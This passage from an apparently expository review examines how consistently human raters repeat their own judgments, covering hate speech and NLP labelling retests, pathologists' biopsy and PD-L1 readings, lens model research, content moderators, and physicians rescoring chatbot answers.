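A large change in the rater's standard fits the evidence better. Suppose a rater marked all 96 comments hateful in one session and only 19 of them hateful in the other. Self-agreement would be 20%, but the rater would still pass every check, because every check was a hateful comment. The rater may have interpreted "hateful" very broadly in one session and narrowly in the other, or may have clicked "hateful" throughout one session to finish quickly. Including some plainly harmless comments among the checks would have exposed a rater who clicked "hateful" every time.

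Abercrombie and colleagues don't explain this rater's result, but they released every label, so anyone can count how many comments the rater called hateful in each session. Kappa would also help, because it would be zero for a rater who chose one label throughout a session and well below zero for one who reversed their labels. If the 74.5% average is taken over raters, leaving out this one of the 22 would raise it to about 77%, a noticeable change that doesn't affect the main finding.

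### Four tasks with contested items

Abercrombie and colleagues ran a retest alongside their review of reporting practice. Sixteen American crowdworkers completed four labelling tasks twice, two weeks apart, with 50 items per task. They decided whether messages were offensive and whether texts were positive, negative or objective in sentiment. They also judged entailment, meaning whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the fourth task, anaphora, they decided whether a word refers to something, as "it" does in "it broke" but not in "it is raining".

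| Task | Possible labels | Self-agreement | Inter-rater agreement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 |
| **All tasks** | | **74.2%** | **66.7%** | **7.5** |

The researchers chose the 200 items from ones on which the original labellers had disagreed strongly, so self-agreement across the full datasets would probably be higher. They call the overall 74.2% remarkably similar to the 74.5% for hate speech, but the similarity is probably at least partly a coincidence, because the hate speech comments weren't chosen for disagreement and two of the four tasks offered three labels instead of two. The two figures don't show that people are generally 75% consistent.

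The instability came from all 16 raters, not just a few careless ones. Individual raters' consistency ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Even if all the raters had been equally consistent, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 3 points over 200 items.

The average self-agreement kappa of 0.23 is not comparable to the 0.49 for hate speech, because it is an average of kappas for single items. Those kappas mainly reflect how consistently raters repeat their own earlier labels when the group is split.

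The researchers had expected more lasting disagreement on the two social tasks, offensive language and sentiment, than on the two linguistic ones. The last column of the table suggests the opposite, with lasting disagreement greatest for entailment, which many researchers treat as having objectively correct answers. Raters may have held stable but different views about how strictly one sentence must follow from another. The ranking is only suggestive, though, because each task had just 50 items.

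### Testing the grid of agreement and self-agreement

Abercrombie and colleagues used the four-task experiment to test their grid, which classifies items by inter-rater agreement and self-agreement. Of the items, 40.0% were straightforward (high on both measures), 36.5% were ambiguous (low on both), and 14.5% were subjective, meaning that raters disagreed with one another but repeated their own labels.

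The remaining 18 items (9.0%) had high agreement between raters but low self-agreement. Small samples explain this combination more simply than a change in the whole group's values, which is one of the grid's explanations but is hard to believe over two weeks. With only 16 raters, an item's measured self-agreement would vary by about 10 points by chance alone. The observed standard deviation between items was 16.3 points, so chance would account for roughly two-fifths of the variance, enough to put many borderline items in the wrong cell.

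Two researchers sorted the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward groups, but the groups did not differ reliably on the two agreement measures (p = 0.26). If the grid worked, the subjective items should have had higher self-agreement than the ambiguous ones.

This failure is only weak evidence against the idea behind the grid. Before the two researchers discussed their differences, their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.02 for anaphora to 0.47 for entailment, so the standard they used to test the grid was very noisy. Noise in both the categories and the agreement figures would hide all but a strong relationship. A better test would use items whose status the researchers had set in advance, such as sentences written to have two meanings.

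The hate speech data weakly support the grid. Across comments, inter-rater agreement and self-agreement correlated at 0.62, so the two overlap but are not interchangeable. The researchers also tested whether features such as length, quotations, and names of social groups predicted which comments were unstable, and none had a strong effect. Nobody yet has a dependable way to identify unstable items from the text alone.

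### What happens as the interval grows

In both experiments the researchers waited two weeks, partly because consistency had fallen with time in two earlier studies. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) asked crowdworkers to rate English words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). Workers saw 180 of these terms twice, at intervals from a few minutes to a few days. The second rating differed from the first in 37% of cases, and this share rose as the interval grew.

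Most changes were small. Ratings that changed did so by 1.27 points on average, and the average change across all repeats, including unchanged ratings, was just under half a point on a nine-point scale. Ratings of single words changed more often than ratings of phrases, but the changes to phrase ratings were slightly larger. For 12 of the 90 phrases, the average difference was at least two points.

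Memory probably explains part of this pattern, since workers are more likely to remember a rating they gave ten minutes ago than one they gave three days ago. Their judgments did not necessarily become less stable over those days.

*Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2010) tested longer intervals on a more technical task. Annotators linked the words of Chinese sentences to the matching words in English translations. The researchers compared each annotator's two sets of links using the F-score, which is 100% when the sets are identical. It was 98.15% after one week, 97.07% after two weeks and 94.51% after a month. The shortfall from 100% almost tripled between one week and one month, but it was still small compared with that in hate speech labelling. The annotators had detailed rules, and many of the links were presumably obvious.

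It is unclear whether self-agreement levels off after two weeks. In the hate speech experiment, raters who came back later were not clearly less consistent than those who came back after two weeks. Abercrombie and colleagues take this as further evidence that two weeks is long enough. In the word alignment experiment, however, the F-score fell by about 1.1 points between the first and second weeks and by another 2.6 points over roughly the next two, a similar weekly rate. Such a gradual decline would be nearly impossible to detect among 22 hate speech raters whose individual scores had a standard deviation of 15.7 points. Two weeks is therefore a reasonable compromise, but self-agreement measured then may not hold for labels that a developer is still using a year later.

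### Raters with training

Much higher self-agreement is possible. For *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) collected things that users had typed or said to three chatbots and had eight gender studies students label the abuse. The students first did three practice rounds of 100 examples. After each round, the researchers revised the labelling scheme and invited the students to discuss examples with low agreement. The students later relabelled a tenth of the data.

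| Judgment | Self-agreement (kappa) | Inter-rater agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive or not | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Severity of abuse | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Type of abuse | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Target of abuse | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Explicit or implicit | 0.72 | 0.26 |

About 20% of all labels were "abusive". If the relabelled sample had the same mix, a kappa of 0.89 would correspond to self-agreement of about 96%, compared with 74.5% for hate speech. Abercrombie and colleagues attribute the difference to the students' expertise and closer supervision.

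Training is a plausible cause, but the two projects differ in other ways. The remarks to chatbots were short, averaging about five to seven words, and most of the abuse was explicit. A short, explicit insult leaves less to interpret than a comment on a political news story. Cercas Curry and colleagues also do not report a retest interval, so the students may have remembered some of their earlier labels. A fair comparison would give trained and untrained raters the same items and the same retest interval.

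The final row of the table shows that the students were fairly consistent with their own earlier labels when separating explicit from implicit abuse, but agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. For example, one student might consider an abusive remark phrased as a question implicit, while another might consider it explicit. More practice with the same instructions might have made each student more consistent without increasing agreement between them.

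Expertise alone does not guarantee stable labels either. The reader in Shvets's study of Sumerian myths had invented the labelling scheme and reread each myth after between five weeks and ten months. Kappa between readings was only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, compared with 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began. Many of the changes arose because, in two of the three myths, the reader tended to go through much the same sequence of story functions each time but start a function one step earlier or later. This kind of instability comes from fuzzy boundaries between neighbouring categories, and a retest that only counts changed labels would not distinguish it from other kinds.

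### When labelling changes the rater

Raters also gain experience between the two occasions, and if their standards improve, some of the changed labels are corrections. Two recent projects offer evidence of this, though both results could have other explanations.

Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had three raters score 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). They picked the 220 texts on which one rater's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two, and added 30 on which the three had differed little or moderately. Two of the raters scored these 250 texts again after four months.

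These two raters' scores had correlated at 0.627 across all 1,000 texts, but at less than 0.25 on the 250 picked for disagreement. At the second scoring, the correlation on the 250 was 0.678. Agreement would have risen even if the raters had not learned to agree, because of regression to the mean. Some texts were in the sample because they truly divide people, and others because someone happened to give them an odd score in the first round. Odd scores seldom recur, so the raters' scores on such a sample will usually be closer in a second round.

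A fourth rater later scored all 1,000 texts, and her scores help to estimate how much of the rise regression to the mean explains. Across the full set, her scores correlated with the first three raters' at 0.627 to 0.675, so she agreed with them at least as much as they agreed with one another. On the 250 texts, her scores correlated with the two returning raters' second scores at 0.420 and 0.403. The researchers had used none of these scores to choose the texts, so regression to the mean alone might be expected to raise the correlation to about 0.41. The returning raters' second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, which suggests that the two raters really had moved closer together.

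Learning is one possible reason. Another is that the returning raters saw the contested texts together in one batch, while the fourth rater saw them mixed in with the rest. One of the returning raters said that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts lower. The fourth rater was also the least sure of her scores, which may have weakened her correlation with the others. Having the same people rescore a random sample of texts would have avoided most of these problems.

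The selection also distorts the self-agreement figures. One rater's first and second scores correlated at 0.579 and the other's at 0.419. Both correlations were lower than the one between the two raters' second scores, although a rater should normally match their own scores better than a colleague's. Many texts were in the sample because their first scores were odd, so the two figures probably understate how consistent the raters were on ordinary texts. Both raters recognised some of the texts, but neither remembered the scores they had given.

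In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 raters looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues about pressure on adolescents. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each rater labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. The study avoided selecting for disagreement.

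On average, raters kept 65% of their technique labels. Their self-agreement averaged 0.442 (0.514 for experts and 0.394 for everyone else) on a version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit when two sets of techniques overlap.

Some of the changes were systematic. The total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but raters used "labeling" 46.4% more often and "liking" 25.2% less often. When they substituted one label for another, they most often changed "liking" to "labeling". They seem to have replaced a vague category with one that describes a specific behaviour. They also worked faster and felt more certain of their answers.

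The evidence that the later labels were better is weaker. Inter-rater agreement rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also gave language models either the early or the late labels as examples and tested how well the models labelled other dialogues. With 30 examples, the score was 0.521 with the early labels and 0.536 with the late ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the test scored the models against labels that the same raters had given between the two rounds. If the raters had settled into new habits by then, the late labels would match those labels better even if the new habits were no improvement.

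The researchers also held a calibration session after the first 30 dialogues to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings. They did not discuss any of the dialogues, but the session may still have changed how raters applied the categories. The experiment had no group that waited three weeks without labelling anything, so it cannot separate the effect of practice from the effects of the session and of time.

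### The missing evidence on moderators

Content moderators apply written rules to harmful material every day, so it would be especially useful to know how consistent they are. Companies do audit their reviewers, and Google researchers describe statistical methods for this in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023). But no platform or research group appears to have published a retest in which the same moderators, paid or volunteer, judged the same cases twice.

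Outsiders can compare a platform's decisions on similar posts. *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election* (Bradshaw, Grossman and McCain, 2023) examined 1,035 posts on Facebook and Twitter. Twitter treated posts making the same claim consistently for 70% of claims, and Facebook's rate was nearly identical. These figures measure the consistency of whole platforms rather than individual moderators. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a moderator reviewed a given post, let alone whether the same moderator reviewed two similar posts.

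*The Gray Area* (2026) draws on 4.3 million entries from the logs of volunteer moderators in 24 Reddit communities over five years. One case in seven was disputed, and almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision. A case counted as disputed only if it involved at least two moderators and at least two different actions, so it would not count if a moderator removed a comment and later restored it with nobody else involved.

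Disagreement between moderators gives a rough limit on how inconsistent each one can be. *Venire* (2024), a study of a tool for sending difficult Reddit cases to a panel, cites two audits in which moderators disagreed in as many as 16% and 23% of cases. If raters judge the same cases independently and their standards stay the same, then on average they cannot disagree with themselves more often than they disagree with one another. The audits would then imply average self-agreement of at least 84% and 77%.

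Both figures are higher than the 74.5% for hate speech, but the cases may differ considerably in difficulty. The figures would also be too high if moderators' standards drifted between occasions, and moderators might not notice this drift in one another. One volunteer interviewed for *Venire* said that moderators very rarely know about each other's decisions.

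## Clinicians and other professionals who judge the same case twice

Medicine, unlike content moderation, has published retests of trained people doing something close to their daily work. One reason is that a laboratory can keep a biopsy, a thin slice of tissue on a glass slide, for decades, and a hospital can keep a scan. Researchers can mix either into a new batch months later, and the doctor sees exactly what they saw before, whereas a living patient would have changed. Hiding the old cases among others matters because doctors who know they are repeating a case may try to recall their first answer or take more care than usual.

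Medical researchers call the wait between readings a washout period. The term comes from drug trials, where it is the time a drug needs to leave the body. Here it is the time a reader needs to forget the case. Researchers also blind the reader by hiding anything that could steer the second judgment. In *Early identification of neoadjuvant therapy non-response via multimodal immune-imaging biomarkers*, a senior pathologist classified breast biopsies, waited eight weeks, and classified them all again without seeing the first readings or the patients' clinical data. A reader who knows that a patient's cancer returned may find more to worry about on the slide. Similarly, a rater who can see that a user complained about a chatbot's answer may find more fault with it.

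### Breast biopsies nine months apart

In a much larger retest, pathologists from eight US states each read 60 breast biopsies, one slide per case, and read the same 60 again at least nine months later. Forty-nine completed both rounds, giving 2,940 pairs of diagnoses. After that long, few can have remembered individual slides.

The diagnoses fell into four categories of increasing seriousness. Benign tissue without atypia is harmless. Atypia means some cells look abnormal but are not cancer, though they raise the risk of cancer later. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), cancerous cells fill a milk duct but have not broken out of it. In invasive cancer, the cancerous cells have spread into the surrounding tissue.

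| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Different pathologists, first reading | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% | 7 |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% | 5 |
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% | 3 |

Pathologists were therefore very consistent about invasive cancer, but were consistent only slightly more than half the time about atypia, which falls in the middle of the diagnostic range. Joann Elmore, whose research compares pathologists' diagnoses, says in University of Washington Magazine's *Solving the breast biopsy puzzle* that the diagnoses in the middle of the range caused the difficulty.

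Most of the disagreement about atypia also occurs within individual pathologists. Two pathologists disagreed 57% of the time, and a single pathologist disagreed with their own earlier reading 47% of the time. By the measure of lasting disagreement that Saravanan and colleagues propose, only the 10-point difference reflects settled differences between people. The researchers describe the two rates of agreement on atypia as similar, but their 95% confidence intervals (47% to 59% for the same pathologist and 41% to 45% for different ones) do not overlap, so some settled differences probably exist. Still, a patient who seeks a second opinion on atypia gets a different answer only slightly more often than if the first pathologist reread the slide.

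The experiment may overstate how unstable diagnoses are in hospitals. A practicing pathologist can usually look at more than one slide, order extra stains or ask a colleague about a doubtful case. Raters of chatbot answers seldom have such options, so in this respect the experiment is more like their work than a pathologist's.

### Why the middle is unstable

Atypia lies between two other categories, so a reading can cross a border in either direction. This alone would make it less stable than a category at the end of the scale, which has only one border. Suppose a pathologist's impression of how serious a slide looks varies between readings with a standard deviation of one unit, whichever slide it is. If an invasive cancer lies one unit beyond the border with DCIS, the pathologist will call it invasive 84% of the time, and two readings will match 73% of the time. If a case of atypia lies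 in the centre of its category, one unit from each border, the pathologist will call it atypia only 68% of the time, and two readings will match 52% of the time.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because DCIS also has two neighbours, yet its self-agreement was 84%, the same as for benign tissue. Atypia may cover a narrower band of appearances than DCIS, so a small change in impression is enough to cross it. Its definition may also be vaguer. The experiment does not separate these possibilities, which have different remedies. Better examples and clearer wording might fix a vague category, but a narrow one will stay unstable unless the scale's designers widen it or merge it with a neighbour.

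The breast biopsy researchers had already grouped 14 diagnostic terms into the four categories, so a pathologist who switched between two terms in the same category counted as consistent. Fewer categories raise self-agreement, as the camera frames in Section 2 showed, but the doubtful cases remain. If a developer replaces "acceptable", "borderline" and "harmful" with two labels, raters have to assign each borderline answer to one of them, and the remaining inconsistency is concentrated in answers near the boundary between the two.

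The position of that border can matter a good deal, as it does in a test used for lung cancer. PD-L1 is a protein that helps some tumours evade the immune system. Pathologists estimate what share of a tumour's cells carry it, and doctors use the result to decide which patients should receive certain immune-based drugs. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a worldwide programme that trained 751 pathologists to make this estimate. Participants scored 15 samples on one day and again on the next. The results include 4,441 pairs of readings, about as many as 300 people would produce by scoring every sample twice.

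| | Cutoff at 1% of cells | Cutoff at 50% of cells |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-agreement** | 95.9% | 91.4% |
| **Kappa** | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| **Negative, then positive** | 73 pairs | 171 pairs |
| **Positive, then negative** | 107 pairs | 207 pairs |

The same people judged the same samples at both cutoffs, but twice as many results changed at the 50% cutoff as at the 1% cutoff. More of the samples may have been near 50%, or people may find it harder to judge whether half the cells are stained than whether almost none are. In either case, a pathologist's self-agreement depends on the cutoff and the set of cases, so it isn't the same across all of them.

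These pathologists were far more stable than those who read breast biopsies for atypia, but their study conditions favored stability. They judged the 15 samples again after one day instead of nine months, so they may have remembered some of them. They were also partway through a training course, which was presumably teaching them to apply one method the same way each time. At both cutoffs, slightly more results changed from positive to negative than the reverse, which is consistent with participants becoming slightly stricter on the second day.

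### Doctors' estimates and other professional judgments

Numerical estimates reveal changes between judgments that would fall in the same category. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which Skånér, Strender and Bring gave 27 general practitioners 45 short case descriptions based on real patients. For each case, the doctors marked a line from 0% to 100% to estimate the probability that the patient had heart failure. They had eight pieces of information, including breathlessness, swollen legs, blood pressure and the size of the heart on an X-ray. Five of the cases appeared twice.

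In 62% of the repeats, the two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other. In another 25% they differed by 11 to 20 points, and in the remaining 13% by more than 20. If every doctor completed all five repeats, about 18 of the 135 pairs differed by more than 20 points. Some doctors were much more consistent than others.

Differences under 10 points may partly reflect how carefully someone marks a line. A gap of more than 20 points is harder to explain that way, but its consequences depend on where it falls. If a doctor sends patients for a heart scan when the estimated probability exceeds 50%, estimates of 40% and 65% for the same patient lead to different care, while estimates of 70% and 95% both lead to a scan. A yes-or-no question would have recorded only the first pair as a change.

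Ashton (2000) reviewed experiments of this kind across the professions, including only those with judgments reasonably like the ones professionals make at work. These experiments clustered in four fields: medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources management, and business. Ashton separated experiments that repeated cases within one session from those that repeated the whole task between a few days and several months later. Average reliability differed between these two groups and across fields.

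Ashton's distinction makes many comparisons between professions unsafe. A profession could look consistent only because researchers studying it tend to repeat cases within the hour. Comparing the two medical experiments above raises the same problem, since the general practitioners seem to have seen their repeated cases in a single booklet, whereas the breast pathologists waited nine months. Ashton also found that the experiments he reviewed varied widely in design and quality, and he called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

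Law was not among the four fields, but Mellers and colleagues cite Dhami and Ayton (2001), who found that magistrates made inconsistent decisions when the same bail cases came up again in a laboratory task. Bail decisions are closer to safety labelling than biopsy readings are, because a magistrate has to weigh competing considerations under a rule that leaves room for discretion.

### What inconsistency costs

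Showing that professionals are inconsistent does not show how much harm this does to their accuracy. Psychologists have studied that question with the lens model, which compares a person's judgments with what actually happened. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, combined 31 studies that used it. Leaving out a term that is usually small, the model is:

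accuracy = knowledge × predictability × consistency

Accuracy is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes. Knowledge measures whether the person gives each clue about the right weight. Predictability is how well anyone could forecast the outcome from those clues, and consistency is how steadily the person applies their own weights across cases. Each has a maximum of 1. Suppose a doctor's knowledge is 0.9 and the predictability of the disease is 0.7. If the doctor were perfectly consistent, their accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. With a consistency of 0.8, it falls to 0.63 × 0.8, or about 0.50, even though the doctor's knowledge is unchanged.

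The model estimates a person's consistency from how well a fixed formula reproduces their judgments, not from a retest. The two measures are related because random changes that appear on a retest also make judgments harder for the formula to reproduce. But a doctor who combines clues in a complicated way, identically every time, would do perfectly on a retest and still appear inconsistent in the model.

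Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, quantified the harm done by inconsistent judgment. They used records from two companies that had hired psychologists to assess 847 candidates for management jobs. Each candidate had ratings on seven qualities, such as leadership, communication and motivation, and the psychologists combined these into an overall rating. Supervisors later rated how well the candidates did their jobs.

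Yu and Kuncel then replaced the psychologists' overall ratings with scores calculated from random weights. They drew seven random positive weights, used the same weights to combine every candidate's seven ratings, and measured how well the resulting scores predicted job performance. They repeated this 10,000 times with new weights. In a second simulation, they drew new weights for each candidate.

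Random weights reliably predicted performance better than the psychologists did when the same weights were applied to every candidate. In two of the three sets of records, the psychologists did about as well as a formula whose weights changed at random with every candidate. Random weights can work because higher scores on all seven qualities go with better performance. A candidate who scores well on most of them will rank near the top under almost any positive weighting that is applied to everyone.

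These results combine each psychologist's own inconsistency with differences between psychologists. Between 23 and 30 psychologists worked on each set of records, with an average of about 8 to 14 candidates each. If one valued leadership and another valued motivation, their combined ratings would look inconsistent even if both were perfectly consistent. Only a retest could have separated the two causes. The supervisors' ratings were also human judgments and had their own errors. Yu and Kuncel recommend either using a system that enforces consistency or averaging the judgments of several experts, and either would help whichever cause was responsible.

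### From diagnoses to safety labels

Unlike most safety raters, clinicians have long training and, often, an eventual outcome that shows whether they were right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists from rival schools, agree that the likely quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its patterns.

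Some medical judgments can be tested for both stability and accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues include an experiment in which nine specialists in nuclear medicine estimated the probability of serious coronary artery disease. The estimates correlated at 0.47 with the results of a later X-ray examination of the arteries, which served as the correct answer. The experiment also contained 60 repeated cases, so the same data could be used to measure stability.

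But many doctors never learn how their judgments turned out. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, patients switch doctors or don't return, and some diagnoses stay uncertain. After a breast biopsy, treatment can also remove the evidence. Ma, Semsarian and colleagues (2023) note in *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* that only about 3% of American women with DCIS forgo both surgery and radiotherapy. For the rest, nobody can find out whether the cells would have spread if left alone.

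Even when a woman goes untreated, the outcome takes years to emerge and is ambiguous. In the studies that Ma and colleagues reviewed, the risk of invasive cancer in untreated low-risk DCIS ranged from 6.5% after 7.5 years to 10.8% after 10 years. Most of these women stayed free of invasive cancer, but that doesn't mean their diagnoses were wrong. When other researchers needed correct answers for breast biopsies, they used a panel of experts, who read every slide independently and then resolved any disagreements through discussion. A safety team does much the same thing when it decides the right labels for a set of chatbot answers.

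Medicine and safety labelling therefore differ least in the doubtful cases, where judgments are least stable in both. The difference also varies within a single safety label. In the sleeping-tablet example, anyone can check whether the chatbot gave the dose printed on the packet, but no later event will show whether the suggestion to ask a pharmacist was enough of a precaution, because that depends on how much caution the policy demands.

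Medicine's methods for running a retest apply fully to safety and preference judgments. Hidden repeats, a washout period and blinding require only two judgments of the same item, not a correct answer. Middle categories should also be unstable here, since the instability comes from noise near a border rather than anything particular to tissue. Developers can expect it for answers that a policy only just allows or forbids, and for preference pairs in which the two answers are almost equally good. Hiring experts is unlikely to remove the problem, since trained pathologists reading breast biopsies repeated a diagnosis of atypia only about half the time.

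The percentages themselves do not carry over, because the categories, the mix of cases and the interval all differ.

A developer also cannot safely treat consistency as a sign of skill. Mellers and colleagues call consistency a "silver standard", for use when nobody can check accuracy or logical coherence. They pair it with discrimination, the ability to judge different cases differently, because a rater who marks everything harmful is perfectly consistent but useless. In support, they cite an experiment in which experienced golfers who did well on the two qualities combined also tended to putt more accurately. The rankings for the combined qualities and for putting accuracy correlated at 0.68, and a similar comparison for mental arithmetic gave 0.46.

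Golf and arithmetic are examples that favour this argument. A golfer's misses mostly scatter around the hole, so a golfer with less scatter will tend to finish closer to it. A safety rater, however, can be consistently wrong, like the one in Section 1 who misread the policy on doses. When there is no outcome to compare a label with, a developer cannot calculate the lens model's measures of knowledge, predictability or accuracy. The developer can measure only consistency, and high consistency is compatible with any value of the other three.

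The meaning of feedback changes in the same way. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a review of lens model experiments, found that the most effective feedback was information about the task. For a doctor, this might be how strongly swollen legs indicate heart failure, which researchers can establish from patients' records. For a safety rater, the nearest equivalent is a policy that specifies how much weight to give a stated dose or a missing warning. Such a policy may well make raters more consistent, but the people who wrote it chose the weights, and researchers cannot use records of past cases to show that those weights are right.

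The difference matters most when standards change over years. Ma and colleagues looked for studies that tested whether pathologists now diagnose DCIS in tissue that their predecessors would have called harmless. They found none, even though stored slides make such a test possible. They did find work in which researchers re-examined old biopsies that had been read as benign and identified DCIS. Across four studies with 136 such cases, between 14% and 53% of the patients later developed invasive cancer. The higher figures suggest that the original readings had missed something. If raters re-examine chatbot answers from several years ago and call some harmful that were originally labelled acceptable, there will often be no later event, like a cancer diagnosis, to show which label was right.

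## Raters who score the same model output twice

Researchers have begun to apply medicine's retest methods to chatbot answers. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) had three physicians compare language models' answers on medical tasks, such as summarising a patient's notes or answering a question about a research abstract. Two weeks later, the physicians compared the same answers again without seeing their first choices. They judged factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness separately. For each criterion, they could pick one model's answer, choose "neutral" if the answers differed little, or choose "none" if no answer was good enough. The researchers hid the models' names and shuffled the answers.

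About 83% of the labels stayed the same between the two rounds. Two versions of the ICC and a set of F1-scores also measure each physician's consistency. The F1-scores measure how well the second round's labels match the first round's, using the first round's labels as the correct answers, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

| | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Physician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ICC for a single rating** | 0.927 | 0.653 | 0.601 |
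| **"Average" ICC** | 0.962 | 0.790 | 0.751 |
| **F1-score, average of 12 comparisons** | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Each of the higher ICCs in the second row is the reliability of the average of one physician's two sessions, as given by the Spearman-Brown formula. For physician 2, that is 2 × 0.653 / 1.653 = 0.790, and the formula also gives the values for the other two physicians. Kocaman and colleagues take these ICCs to mean that collective evaluations are more consistent than individual ones, but they don't describe the three physicians as a group. A developer who collects one rating per answer should expect the reliability in the first row.

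Physician 1 looks far more consistent than the other two by ICC, but all three have similar F1-scores. One possible reason is that an ICC treats labels as numbers, and "neutral" and "none" have no natural place on a number line. If the four options are coded 1 to 4, a switch from 1 to 4 adds nine times as much squared error as a switch from 1 to 2. Physician 1 may have changed nearly as many labels as the others, but between options with neighbouring codes. The 83% is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on the coding. It is also more impressive with four options than it would be with a yes-or-no label.

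The article doesn't state how many cases the physicians repeated. The researchers wrote 500 test cases and set aside 100 of them to measure agreement. The degrees of freedom in one analysis of agreement between physicians correspond to 50 cases. If the retest also used 50, the 95% confidence interval for physician 3's ICC would be about 0.39 to 0.75.

The physicians agreed with themselves much more than with one another. When they compared the factuality of one medical model's answers with that of GPT-4o's, the ICC between physicians was only 0.08. Kocaman and colleagues conclude that factuality is the hardest quality to judge consistently, which is true between physicians. But each physician was about as consistent on factuality as on the other qualities, with F1-scores averaging 0.83 for factuality and 0.84 for both relevance and conciseness. The disagreement about factuality therefore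 seems to come mostly from stable differences between physicians, like the disagreement about entailment in the four-task experiment.

Specialisation could produce this pattern. The panel's three members, a neurologist, a blood and cancer specialist, and a professor of pathophysiology, each judged every case, whatever its field. The researchers noticed many "neutral" choices in specialised areas. A doctor who always chooses "neutral" outside their own field will repeat those labels perfectly without forming a view of either answer.

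The study also has a conflict of interest, because all four authors work for John Snow Labs, which built two of the three models. The article describes the physicians as external contractors in one place and as employees in another. Hiding the models' names protects against open favouritism, but physicians could still consistently prefer a recognisable style. The authors acknowledge training their models to be brief. A physician who likes short answers will choose them in both sessions, which raises self-agreement whether or not the short answers are better.

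### Two smaller retests

*Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions* (Smyth and Tsichlaki, 2026) used a longer interval but a single rater. An orthodontist scored 60 answers that three chatbots gave about the risks and benefits of orthognathic treatment, which combines braces with jaw surgery. Four weeks later, the orthodontist rescored 20 of the answers in a new random order. Kappa between the two rounds was 0.691 for accuracy, 0.795 for how trustworthy and transparent the information was, and 0.753 for overall quality.

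Twenty answers are too few to rank these three qualities. For example, a kappa of 0.691 would result if 17 of the 20 accuracy scores matched and chance agreement was 51.5%, and one more changed score would then lower kappa by 0.10. A second researcher scored all 60 answers, and kappa for accuracy between the two people was 0.812, which is oddly higher than for the repeated scores. The small sample may explain this too, since the gap amounts to little more than one answer in 20.

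The scoring rules guaranteed that some labels would stay the same in the retest. One chatbot, Google's Gemini, refused to answer three of the questions about risks. Smyth and Tsichlaki had decided beforehand to give every refusal the lowest score for accuracy and quality, even though refusing might be the right choice on safety grounds. A random retest sample of 20 answers would contain one refusal on average, so the effect on kappa was probably small. But the rule also removed the study's only safety judgment, whether the chatbot was right to refuse.

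The third planned retest is in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, the similarity study described in Section 1. Each repeat came later in the same survey of 41 or 42 items, after at least 12 other items, so the delay the researchers call "substantial" was probably a matter of minutes. Each of the eight raters saw three repeated pairs, which gives 24 repeats for each kind of similarity.

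| | Same score both times | Average change on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall similarity** | 16 of 24 | 0.33 |
| **Similarity of form** | 18 of 24 | 0.25 |
| **Similarity of meaning** | 19 of 24 | 0.21 |

Every change was exactly one point, so the two columns contain the same information. Some raters may have remembered their first score a dozen items later, and swapping the order of the two responses would have done little to prevent that, because the correct similarity score is the same in either order. The raters were also judging only how similar the responses were, and someone who scores similarity consistently can still change their mind about which response is better or whether either is harmful.

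### Accidental repeats in PRISM

Planned retests are scarce, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They used software that measures similarity in meaning to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale.

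| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| **What people scored** | How good a chatbot's answer was | How harmful it would be to answer a prompt |
| **Similar pairs scored by one person** | 683 | 673 |
| **Pairs at least 15 points apart** | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| **Median rater's share of such pairs** | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The paper uses 15 points because that is about one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's paired scores, and it describes a gap of that size as more than ordinary noise. But one standard deviation is an ordinary amount of variation, since about a third of pairs would have a larger gap if the differences followed a bell curve centred on zero.

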